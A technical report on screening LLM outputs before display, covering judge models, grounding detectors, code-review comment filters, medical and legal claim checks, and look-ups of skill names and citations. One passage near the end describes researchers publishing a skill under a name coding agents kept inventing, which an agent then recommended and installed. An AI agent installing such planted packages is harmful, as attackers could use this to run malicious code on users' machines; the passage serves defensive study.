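# Screening AI outputs for errors, irrelevance and vagueness before users see them

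## What a second check does and which faults it must stop

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write fluently even when they are wrong. Many products built on them therefore check the output before users see it. The first model, the generator, writes a batch of candidates, such as answers, summaries, warnings or comments. A second stage, the filter, examines each candidate and either shows it to the user or withholds it. The filter may be a judge model (another LLM, prompted or trained to assess the generator's output), a classifier (a smaller model trained on labelled examples to give a score or a yes/no verdict), a mechanical test such as running some code, or a chain of these.

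A support desk can check a drafted reply against its help pages this way, and a hospital can check a drafted summary against the patient's record. But most of the detailed public evidence comes from tools that comment on programmers' code, so this report often uses three programming terms. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared body of code. The diff is the line-by-line record of what the proposal adds and removes. A review comment is a remark that a human or machine reviewer attaches to particular lines of the diff for the author to read before the changes are merged.

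Code review supplies so much evidence partly because it is so common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's own AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. The other reason is that code review leaves a record. Each comment is attached to a specific place in the code, which the author then edits or leaves alone. Someone who reads a wrong summary usually just closes it, which leaves nothing to count.

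### From request to display

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlassian's system for commenting on code changes. When a programmer opens a pull request, the system copies the repository and collects the diff, the request's title and description, and any linked issue from Jira, Atlassian's project tracker. A generator model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the study) uses this material and written review guidelines to produce candidate comments, each with a file and a line number. A judge model then marks each comment true or false for whether it fits the change. Comments that pass go to a classifier that has learned from more than 50,000 earlier comments which ones led programmers to change their code. The system posts the comments that pass both checks on the pull request, where people decide what to do about them.

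*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of hallucination, a statement that is false or that the model's source material does not support, which can serve as a candidate to follow through these steps. A programmer has changed a few lines of Java. The old code fetched a user's record and waited for it. The new code fetches the record in the background and returns an error if the fetch fails. The generator comments that the change looks vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips database commands into an input that the program then pastes into a query. It recommends prepared statements, the standard remedy.

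The comment is false, though it sounds as if an experienced reviewer wrote it. The diff contains no SQL, builds no query, joins no strings and leaves the database access unchanged. In a pipeline like Atlassian's, the judge model would receive the comment and the diff together, look for a line that supports the claim, find none and output "false", so the programmer would never see the comment. If the judge missed the error, the classifier might well let the comment through, because a comment that names a danger, a place and a remedy closely resembles the ones programmers act on.

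Other companies arrange the steps differently. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes Uber's system, in which a second prompt gives each comment a confidence score, another step merges overlapping comments, and a last one suppresses whole categories of comment that Uber's engineers have tended not to value. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers that send their findings to a coordinating model, which drops speculation, nitpicks and false alarms and can open the source code when a finding is uncertain. Anthropic's documentation for its product *Code Review* describes several agents that propose findings in parallel and a verification step that tests them against how the code actually behaves. The system then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. GitHub reports that its reviewer makes no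 comments in 29 percent of reviews, and considers this a good thing.

### Four faults

Some candidates contradict their source. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteDance's AI code reviewer, gives the example of a comment telling a programmer to remove the underscore from the variable name "basicInfoInstantHome". The name has no underscore, and the comment's "corrected" version was identical to the original. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source projects and read a sample of the arguments that followed. In one, the AI reviewer warned about a possible input problem, and the programmer replied that code four lines above handled it.

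The SQL comment has a different fault because its source, the diff, neither supports nor contradicts it. The diff does not prove that the database access is safe, since the function that fetches the user might build its query badly in another file. A builder can reject a claim that contradicts the source, but an unsupported claim could still be true, so the builder has to choose between withholding it and looking further. Published counts often combine the two faults. The HalluJudge team had people label 143 AI-written comments, and they marked 32 (22 percent) as "misaligned" with the diff, a label that covers contradictions, unsupported claims and remarks outside the scope of the change.

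Some candidates are true but still not worth showing. ByteDance's tool flagged a "magic number", a bare 100 in the code with no name to explain it. The coding standards for the language discourage this, so the comment was correct, but the programmer gave it a thumbs-down. Uber's example is a performance warning on code whose speed does not matter. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), goes further and argues that a correct comment can have negative value, as when it points out a typo in someone's personal research notebook. Other comments are more plainly irrelevant, such as "I saw something similar in another project", which is on Atlassian's list of things to remove.

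A harder case of the same fault is the comment that describes the code accurately and objects to something the author did on purpose. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112 of them the programmer was defending a deliberate choice, against 67 in which the comment was simply wrong. One tool proposed guarding against a missing value, and the programmer answered that the team had discussed it and preferred the program to fail with an error. A filter that sees only the diff has no way of knowing that. (The sample leans towards people who bother to answer: of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 drew any reply.)

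The last group is candidates too vague to act on, such as Atlassian's examples "Needs improvement" and "Is this the best way?". Checking facts does not help much here, because "Needs improvement" contains no claim definite enough to be false. A candidate can also have more than one fault. Cloudflare recalls that in its first attempt, it pasted a diff into a rough prompt and did not filter the output. The model kept advising engineers to consider adding error handling to functions that already had it, which is both vague and wrong.

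The mix of faults that users see depends on what the filter already removes. Sun and colleagues surveyed 137 users of ByteDance's tool, and 35 had complaints. Seventeen complained of correct but unnecessary comments, fifteen of incorrect ones, two of irrelevant ones and one of comments that were hard to understand. The tool already had a filter against factual errors, so these complaints cover only the faults that got past it. Rejection rates are also a poor guide to error rates. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3 percent of 31,073 reviews by the commercial tool CodeRabbit, but its "rejected" category includes both incorrect reviews and reviews that went against the developer's preferences or intentions.

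### Why builders add a separate stage

The obvious alternative is to improve the generator until it stops writing bad comments. Builders give two reasons for not relying on that.

Sun and colleagues found that programmers who face a large number of comments stop sorting the good from the bad and ignore all of them. Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers at Uber tune out in the same way, and Trębacz and colleagues expect people to bypass any reviewer that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. If that is right, a bad comment wastes the minute spent reading it and also leads readers to ignore good comments.

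These are builders' observations of their own users, and the outside evidence is thinner. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 percent reported too many AI comments and 53 percent reported comments that were too long or complex. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that were never merged. In 60.2 percent of them, at most 30 percent of the comments contained keywords suggesting a serious problem. They take this as confirmation that noise contributes to abandonment, but the figure can't really show that because they did not calculate the same ratio for successful pull requests.

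The other reason for a second check is that training the generator did not eliminate its errors. ByteDance fine-tuned its generator (trained it further on examples of the task), improved the examples and tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. According to Sun and colleagues, the generator still invented faults and made factual errors, and the company then added a second model to check the first. Similarly, Uber found that a single prompt, even with strong models, produced hallucinated issues, duplicates and uneven quality.

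A second model of much the same kind can catch the first one's errors because checking is an easier job. The generator has to search a whole code change for possible faults, while the filter checks one stated claim at a given location. Trębacz and colleagues make a parallel point about code itself, that writing a correct change takes a broad search while refuting a bad one usually takes a few targeted checks. Generators have improved a great deal since ByteDance's trial, which used a model that is now old, but Cloudflare's 2026 system and Anthropic's current one both still have a separate checking step.

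### Counting what a filter does

Every candidate is either good or bad, and the filter either shows it or withholds it, which gives four counts. The counts below come from the percentages that Sun and colleagues report for ByteDance's chosen filter on a test of 400 comments, where "good" means correct.

| | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 138 | 41 | 179 |
| Withheld | 62 | 159 | 221 |
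| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The filter removed 159 of 200 bad candidates, a catch rate of 79.5 percent. It also removed 62 of 200 good candidates, a loss rate of 31 percent. Of the 179 comments displayed, 138 were good, so the precision of shown outputs was 77.1 percent. Without the filter it would have been 50 percent.

Precision depends on the generator as well as the filter. Suppose a better generator wrote 360 good comments out of 400, and the catch and loss rates stayed the same. The filter would let through about 248 good comments and 8 bad ones, a precision of nearly 97 percent. But it would also discard about 112 good comments to stop 32 bad ones, so the builder might reasonably consider removing it.

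Most papers report "precision" and "recall" instead of these measures, and the meaning of both depends on what a paper counts as a "positive". For Sun and colleagues, a positive is a correct comment, so their precision is the precision of shown outputs (77.1 percent) and their recall is the share of good comments kept (69 percent). In the HalluJudge study, a positive is a hallucinated comment, so precision is the share of flagged comments that are bad and recall is the catch rate. Scored that way, the filter in the table would have a precision of 71.9 percent and a recall of 79.5 percent, though its decisions would be unchanged. Trębacz and colleagues use recall for the share of real bugs in the code that the reviewer finds, so a bug the generator never mentioned counts as a miss. Readers can't compare these figures across papers without first working out which counts went into them.

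All of this requires somebody to label comments as good or bad, which is slow. A faster substitute in code review is the resolution rate, the share of review comments after which the commented code was changed. It is only a proxy, since a programmer may edit a line for some other reason. Atlassian counts a comment as resolved if the next commit (the next saved set of changes) alters the lines in question and settles the issue. ByteDance's version, the Outdated Rate, is the share of comments seen by programmers within a one-week window for which a later commit modified any line in the flagged range.

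Other definitions give very different numbers. Cynthia and colleagues count a comment as resolved when someone on the project marks the discussion as resolved, and by that measure GitHub's Copilot scores 72.9 percent. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao asked an LLM whether each comment had been dealt with by the time of the merge, and Copilot scores 46.69 percent. The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the samples of projects also differ and Zhao's employer, Cursor, sells a competing reviewer.

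It is fairer to compare the tool with human reviewers at the same company, using the same definition. At Atlassian, 38.70 percent of the tool's comments led to a resolution, against 44.45 percent of comments written by people. At ByteDance, the tool's rate reached 26.7 percent on Go code, while the human rate varied between 35 and 46 percent. By these measures, more than half of human reviewers' comments also lead to no change.

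## Checking an output against the material it is about

A filter compares a candidate output with its source to catch contradictions and unsupported claims. This comparison does not show whether a claim is true. An unsupported claim may be true, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, points out that a claim may also match its source and still be false.

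### The four steps

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a medical system that follows the usual procedure. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions on heart disease from memory, and the system then checked each answer against four European Society of Cardiology guidelines.

A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It separates general medical claims from claims about the particular patient, because a guideline can't confirm or refute someone's age. A search then finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each general claim. GPT-4.1-mini uses those passages to label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", and gives a one-sentence reason. If any claim is refuted, the system sends the whole answer back for rewriting.

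A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. If the splitter drops the age from "patients over 75 need a yearly test", the judge may correctly refute a claim that wasn't in the answer. If the search returns the wrong passages, even a perfect judge lacks the evidence to check the claim.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. HalluJudge, Atlassian's judge for code review comments, uses a strict one. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues treat a comment as a set of claims and score each claim 1 if something in the diff fully supports it and 0 otherwise, so a partly right claim scores 0. If any claim scores 0, they count the whole comment as a hallucination.

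Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a more lenient method. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model to answer from.) The service treats each sentence as one claim, so if a sentence names Google's founders correctly but dates the company to 1975, the whole sentence counts as unsupported. It then gives the whole text a score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud describes as roughly the share of supported claims. A ten-sentence answer with one wrong drug dose could therefore score about 0.9.

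The strict rule would stop that answer, but it also withholds a larger share of flawless outputs as the number of claims grows. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, the rule will withhold 5 percent of flawless comments with one claim, 23 percent of those with five, and 40 percent of flawless answers with ten. These false alarms are tolerable for short review comments, but much less so for long answers.

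HalluJudge illustrates the rule with an AI reviewer's comment on Java code. In Java, a `String` is plain text, while an `Optional` is a wrapper that may or may not contain a value. A programmer had added a line that fetches a request's authorization header with `getHeader`, checks that the result is not null, and logs its length. The AI reviewer suggested replacing the null check with a call to `isPresent()` on "the Optional returned by getHeader".

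The comment makes or implies three claims. The first, that the code checks for null, is correct. The second, that `getHeader` returns an `Optional`, is wrong, because the new line calls `length()` on the result, a method that strings have and Optionals don't. The third, that `isPresent()` would work here, depends on the same mistake, and the suggested code would not compile. One supported claim is not enough to make the comment acceptable, and the judge gave it the worst possible score. The judge also suggested, plausibly, that the generator may have confused `getHeader` with the surrounding method, which does return an `Optional<String>`.

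The judge could settle this from the diff only because the programmer happened to call `length()`. If the new line had only compared the header with null, the diff would not have shown the header's type.

### HalluJudge's results

The simplest way to check an output against its material is to prompt a general-purpose LLM. HalluJudge's basic prompt defines a misaligned comment, supplies the diff and the comment, and asks for a score from 0 (every claim has support) to 4 (none has), with an explanation that refers to specific lines. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call this direct assessment and compared it with three longer prompts. The few-shot prompt adds five worked examples, one for each score. The multi-step prompt lists the stages of the check for the model to follow in order. The tree-of-thoughts prompt tells the model to look for evidence that the comment is grounded, then for evidence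 that it isn't. The model must then match each claim to lines of the diff and consider what would need outside information, before weighing all of this and deciding.

They tried each prompt with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 on the 143 labelled comments, 32 of which were hallucinations. Three generators had written the comments about 97 pull requests. Two researchers had labelled every comment, and a third broke ties. The first two agreed well, scoring between 0.78 and 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

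| Prompt | Gemini 3: precision / recall / F1 | GPT-5.1: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.83 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Few-shot | 0.81 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Multi-step | 0.81 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.76 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is high only when both are high. Tree of thoughts did best with both models, followed by the simple direct prompt. Averaging the scores from all four prompts did not help, and gave an F1 of 0.81 with Gemini 3.

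A direct check cost about $0.009 with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. Tree of thoughts added $0.005 with Gemini 3 and $0.007 with GPT-5.1. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so checking each one directly with Gemini 3 would cost about $360 a month.

The reported numbers are inconsistent with reading HalluJudge's top score of 0.85 as the share of hallucinations it catches. In the few-shot row for GPT-5.1, the harmonic mean of 0.75 and 0.64 is 0.69, but the table has 0.67, a gap too large to come from rounding. In the best row, no single run could have a recall of 0.85, because catching 27 of the 32 hallucinations would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88.

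A likely explanation is that the researchers calculated each measure separately for hallucinated and grounded comments, then averaged the two results in proportion to the size of each group. If so, "recall" is the share of all 143 verdicts that were right, and the best judge would be right 85 percent of the time. A judge that always answered "grounded" would catch no hallucinations but would still be right on 111 of the 143 comments, or 78 percent. It would be more accurate than GPT-5.1 with the few-shot prompt, at 64 percent.

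The results would then omit the catch rate, which is what a builder most needs to know. If the averages are of this kind, the rounded figures in the best row fit anything from 18 to 23 hallucinations caught out of 32, or roughly 56 to 72 percent. That would still make a useful filter at under two cents a comment, though a weaker one than the headline suggests. The sample is also small. On this reading, the best prompt and the direct one differ by about half a dozen comments.

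### Small models trained for the job

A builder can also use a much smaller model that only compares a text with its source. Researchers call the underlying task entailment, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. *MiniCheck* (2024), which made this approach popular, used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors and trained small models to spot them. One of these models, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time and cost 400 times less to run.

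Vectara, a company that sells document search and question answering, makes another widely used detector, HHEM. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The free version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* distinguishes this version from the commercial one that the company uses for its public ranking of LLMs, so results for one don't apply to the other.

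LettuceDetect locates errors more finely by labelling each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer as supported or unsupported. It covers seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 2 billion parameters that writes out the unsupported phrases and identifies the type of error.

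*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) tests several of these tools on the same 2,700 answers. The answers come from RAGTruth, a collection of texts by six LLMs in which people marked the unsupported words. About 35 percent of the answers contain at least one unsupported passage.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 | 0.577 | not comparable |
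| Prompted judge, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.239 | not comparable |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Grounding probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Probe and LettuceDetect-large together | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers invented the grounding probe themselves. A language model reads the source, the question and the answer but writes nothing, and a simple classifier classifies the answer from the model's internal activity. Flagging every answer would give an F1 score of 0.52 on this set, so MiniCheck's 0.577 is only slightly better.

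LettuceDetect had an advantage because its makers trained it on other answers from RAGTruth, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with their probe. MiniCheck and the prompted judges were not trained on RAGTruth answers. Two of the three researchers who ran the test also created LettuceDetect. The prompted judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence of how a judge built on a leading model would perform.

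*SIRIN* (2026) measures the effect of training more cleanly because it tests the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, before and after fine-tuning. The model's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.92 on RAGTruth summaries and from 0.76 to 0.94 on question answering. Two smaller fine-tuned models reached only about 0.63 on the summaries, so size still mattered after training. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with small models. After training on data for the task, they came close to GPT-4o's accuracy and were far faster.

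*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares larger prompted judges with other detectors, though its models are now old and several of its contributors work for Vectara. It scores each detector on four sets of human-labelled summaries by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed. Guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-4o did best with 77.4 percent, against 73.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and 67.1 percent for the free HHEM. No detector scored above 69 percent on FaithBench, a set chosen because detectors disagreed about its articles.

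Their results also suggest that whether to split an output into claims depends on the model. A small version of MiniCheck scored 68.8 percent when it checked claim by claim and 62.5 percent when it checked whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, scoring 77.4 percent compared with 73.0 percent claim by claim, although the prompts also differed. A large model can probably use the surrounding sentences to interpret a claim, and splitting removes them.

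Tamber and colleagues got their best result on FaithBench, 84 percent, by showing the judge other summaries of the same article with people's notes on the errors in them. This method suits a company comparing generators on a fixed set of articles, but a live product rarely has such notes for a document a user has just uploaded.

### Detectors outside their home ground

Detectors that score well on summaries and document questions may do poorly on other material. Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on 2,015 answers from a coding assistant, half of them with small planted errors such as an invented method name or a wrong condition. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck caught every bad answer, but its precision was only 0.50, which means it flagged nearly everything, since half the answers were bad. The free HHEM also had a precision of 0.50, while Lynx and Granite Guardian had 0.52 and 0.53.

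LettuceDetect-large had an F1 of 0.684 for whole answers, only slightly above the 0.67 that flagging every answer would have scored. Very large models prompted to act as judges did little better, with 0.70 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, and 0.69 for gpt-oss-120b. The new 2-billion-parameter detector scored 0.835, helped by training on errors that the researchers had planted in other projects in the same way as in the test. Its lead could be smaller on errors that arise naturally.

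Most of the judges' mistakes came from flagging correct new code as unsupported because it did not appear in the source. That test works for summaries, which should contain nothing new, but a code fix has to add something. The judge should instead check whether the new lines follow from the request and fit the existing code, though explaining this in the prompt to Nemotron-3-Ultra helped only a little. Review comments raise a similar difficulty, since a suggested improvement is by definition not in the diff.

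Published scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between detectors unless they come from the same test. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the test counts characters, words, names or sentences.

Cloud companies sell ready-made grounding checks, which the comparisons above don't include. Google's service returns a score and citations in under half a second, according to Google Cloud. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's service, which needs both the source and the user's question. It has separate thresholds for grounding and relevance, and builders can either block a failed response or just record the result. In Microsoft's example, a reply gives a product's version as 2.1 where the source has 2.2. Microsoft's service flags the number and can correct it,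 but supports only English.

Builders who use these services don't have to run a model themselves, but they still need to test it. The consultancy Caylent tried Amazon's check in a chatbot and found that it worked well on short, isolated questions. In longer conversations, the check often gave low scores even to well-grounded replies, although it had the whole chat history and the retrieved documents. AWS now offers a tier that supports conversation, so this result may not hold for the current service.

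### Matching a citation and judging a medical claim

Two studies from 2026 show how much the difficulty of checking an output depends on what the filter has to compare. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract legal issues and citations from Italian tax-court judgments. The model sometimes cited laws or cases that the judgment never mentions, so they added a mechanical filter.

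The filter first removes spaces and punctuation and looks for the exact citation in the judgment. If that fails, it converts the citation to a standard legal identifier and compares it with the identifiers of everything the judgment cites. If that also fails, it looks for the citation's number with the right year within 100 characters of it. General legal principles have no numbers, so the filter accepts one only if it matches the text and is on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

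Across 50 judgments, the model produced 264 citations, of which 31 were false. The filter removed 29 of the false citations (94 percent) and wrongly removed 7 of the 233 valid ones (3 percent), reducing the share of false citations from 11.7 to 0.9 percent. It caught all 20 false citations of supposed legal principles and 9 of the 11 false references to laws, cases and the like. The two it missed named the wrong court, but their number and year happened to match figures in the judgment.

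The cardiology check had a harder task and did much worse. Masimov and colleagues ran it three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines, then reviewed all 606 claims flagged on the first pass. A practising doctor confirmed the ones they judged to be real errors. Only 284 of the 606 were hallucinations. The guideline supported another 235, which the check had flagged wrongly. A further 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Depending on the search method, 44.7 to 50.6 percent of flags were right.

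The cardiology check's flags were correct far less often than the legal filter's removals, of which 29 of 36 were right, but the two are closer in how often they reject something sound. The cardiology check passed 14,274 claims and raised 322 flags that were not true hallucinations, so it flagged only about 2 percent of the sound claims. Errors were rarer among the medical claims than among the legal citations, and when errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches even if a check seldom flags a sound claim.

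The checks differ more in what they miss. The audit found 59 distinct errors, and a single run of the cardiology check caught between 36 and 41 percent of them. The true figure could be lower, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged. To estimate how many errors the check missed, the same doctor reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The review suggests that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 in total, compared with the 284 instances the check caught. This also gives a catch rate of about 40 percent, but with a wide margin of error, because the 3.2 percent could be anything from 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

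A computer can check exactly whether a citation appears in the judgment and whether two numbers match. Most of the 59 medical errors were close to the correct statement. Twenty-five had a wrong number, such as a shifted dose or cut-off, and another 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". The judge has to work out whether a passage is about the same kind of patient, whether different wording means the same thing, and whether an apparent conflict is real. It accepted one error that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A simple comparison of numbers might have caught that, and Masimov and colleagues suggest adding one.

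The judge was also inconsistent. Of the errors it caught over three runs, it caught only about 12 percent in every run. Combining the three runs raised the share of errors caught to between 71 and 80 percent, though this would also produce more false alarms. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, read the same passages and made the same mistake on 113 of the 235 claims the first judge had wrongly flagged.

The legal filter checks only that a citation occurs in the judgment, so its success does not show that the citation is relevant or that the model explained it correctly. The experts considered about 73 percent of the remaining citations relevant to the legal issue that the model had attached them to, and about 80 percent of the model's explanations for why the judge cited something were right. Piccioli and colleagues did not try to check the free text automatically, noting that this would require another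 LLM, which could also hallucinate.

HalluJudge's task falls between these two. It has to judge meaning, as the cardiology check does, but the whole diff fits into the prompt, so there is no search that could fetch the wrong passage.

### When the deciding fact lies elsewhere

A judge can check claims only against the material it receives. If the earlier SQL warning had been correct because of an unsafe query in another file, the judge would still have had no evidence for the warning.

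Correct code often calls functions defined in other files, so a judge that sees only part of the project cannot distinguish a real function from an invented one. Kovács and colleagues ran into this problem while building their test. They looked up the definitions of the functions each answer used, as they stood at the time of the change, and added them to the source material. For functions from outside libraries, they added entries from the documentation. Without these additions, many correct answers would have seemed to contain made-up names.

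In the cardiology study, the 87 flagged claims that agreed with another source or another version of the guideline had a similar cause. Searching only the relevant section of the relevant guideline helped somewhat. The share of correct flags rose from 46.8 to 50.6 percent, and over three runs the check caught 47 of the 59 known errors, up from 42. This filter required knowing in advance which section each question came from, and that information may not be available in a product.

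Supplying all the source material also carries risks. Google Cloud recommends giving its service smaller pieces of source text rather than one very large one. Caylent suspected that the growing amount of text was one reason scores fell as its conversations went on.

Some gaps will remain, and the cardiology system accepts the resulting unsupported claims, while HalluJudge rejects them. Under HalluJudge's instructions, even an accurate remark can count as misaligned if it strays outside the scope of the change. Its filter will therefore tend to remove comments about how a change affects code elsewhere, including correct ones.

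Summaries show the same trade-off. FaithBench uses the label "benign" for details that are true but absent from the article, such as a well-known person's job title. Tamber and colleagues' judge flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose only fault was of this kind. That may be too strict for a news digest but right for a summary of a patient's record, because a detail that is usually true could be false for that patient.

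Rejecting unsupported claims does little harm when the output is one of many and users won't miss it. When a missed warning could cause harm, it makes more sense to fetch the missing file or passage and check again, as Cloudflare's coordinating model does when it reads the source code. But more context does not help if the source is out of date. A support reply that accurately repeats last year's refund policy from an old help page will pass every check against that page.

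## Checking by looking up, running or asking again

Often the filter has no text to compare a candidate with. An assistant working from memory may recommend a research paper, a software package or a fix for a suspected bug, and nothing in its prompt shows whether the paper or package exists or the bug is real. The filter then has to get evidence elsewhere. It can search a catalogue, run code, or ask the model again and see whether the answer changes.

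### Looking up a name

The simplest of these checks is to search a catalogue for a name that appears in the candidate. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for "skills", small bundles of written instructions that teach an AI agent to do one task. Public registries list too many skills to browse (one has more than 1.7 million), so users tend to ask the agent which one to install, and the agent often makes up a name.

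Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 set-ups, four plain LLMs and eight agents. They converted each recommended name to lower case with hyphens between the words, then searched for it in an index of the main registries. If the index had no match, they searched GitHub for a skill file with that name and opened the file to confirm the match. They counted a name as invented only if both searches failed. Every set-up invented names, which made up 6.5 to 62.0 percent of the distinct names it recommended.

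Eleven of the 12 set-ups could search the web and were instructed to do so before recommending anything, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented 49.4 percent of its skill names. A web search for "file-system-operations" returns many pages because software commonly works with files, but no registry has a skill with that name. Checking the wrong registry would also mislead, since 851 of the 5,669 invented names belong to real packages on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript code.

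Even a lookup in the right registry shows only that something with that name exists. An attacker can ask popular agents for recommendations, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish a malicious skill under one of them. Yuan and colleagues tried this with a harmless skill called "classification-model-builder", a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept inventing. After they published it on GitHub, Claude Code still recommended it and, when told to install it, found and installed their version. An existence check would have passed the skill, so to catch this attack a filter would also have to check who published it and how recently.

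A real name can still be the wrong one. When Yuan and colleagues gave four open models a list of ten real skills to choose from for each request, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8 to 3.2 percent, but none of the models named the correct skill more than 16 percent of the time.

### Looking up a citation

A citation is harder to check than a name because it has several parts, any of which may be wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers it audited from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The following year ICLR, another such conference, ran an automatic reference checker and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented citations, but it also reported a significant number of false alarms.

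HALLMARK, a test for such checkers, has 2,526 references, some real and the rest with one of 14 kinds of error. For example, a reference may have a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) that leads nowhere, combine a real title with another paper's authors, or change a word or two of a real title. The table gives catch and loss rates for the largest part of the test, which has 1,119 references, and counts each flag as a rejection.

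| Checker | Catch rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a look-up tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| Look-up tool first, Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

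Sonnet 4.6 was the best at catching false references among the checkers that Kim and colleagues rank, missing about 8 percent. It was weakest on swapped authors and slightly wrong titles. It looked nothing up, so its score mostly reflects how much of the literature it has memorized. Swapped authors are hard to spot from memory, but a checker can catch them easily by comparing the reference with the paper's database record.

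Look-ups reduced the misses to between 1 and 3 percent, but loss rates were above 40 percent because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Public databases such as CrossRef and OpenAlex each lack many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check it if just one database has no match.

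Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, compares a reference with database records by fixed rules and labels it verified, hallucinated or uncertain. In the last row of the table, only the uncertain references went on to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five look-ups. This kept nearly all the catches and removed most of the false alarms. However, they developed the program alongside the test and treat its results as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

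If 2 percent of references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, Sonnet 4.6's loss rate of 16 percent means that only about one in ten of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the false references, but about 16 percent of its flags would be right, the best result for any of the ranked checkers. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the two-stage check's flags would be right.

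These rates also change with the prompt and over time. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 150 references with four prompt wordings. Changing the wording shifted each model's loss rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. Opus 4.7's loss rate rose from 7.2 percent in May 2026 to 15.4 percent in September, which they attribute to drift in the hosted service. Builders can therefore use published results to choose between models, but they have to measure the false alarms again with their own prompt and model version.

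Recent papers are the hardest to check. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9 percent of real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as false. Looking them up in a database may not help, because databases are slow to add new papers.

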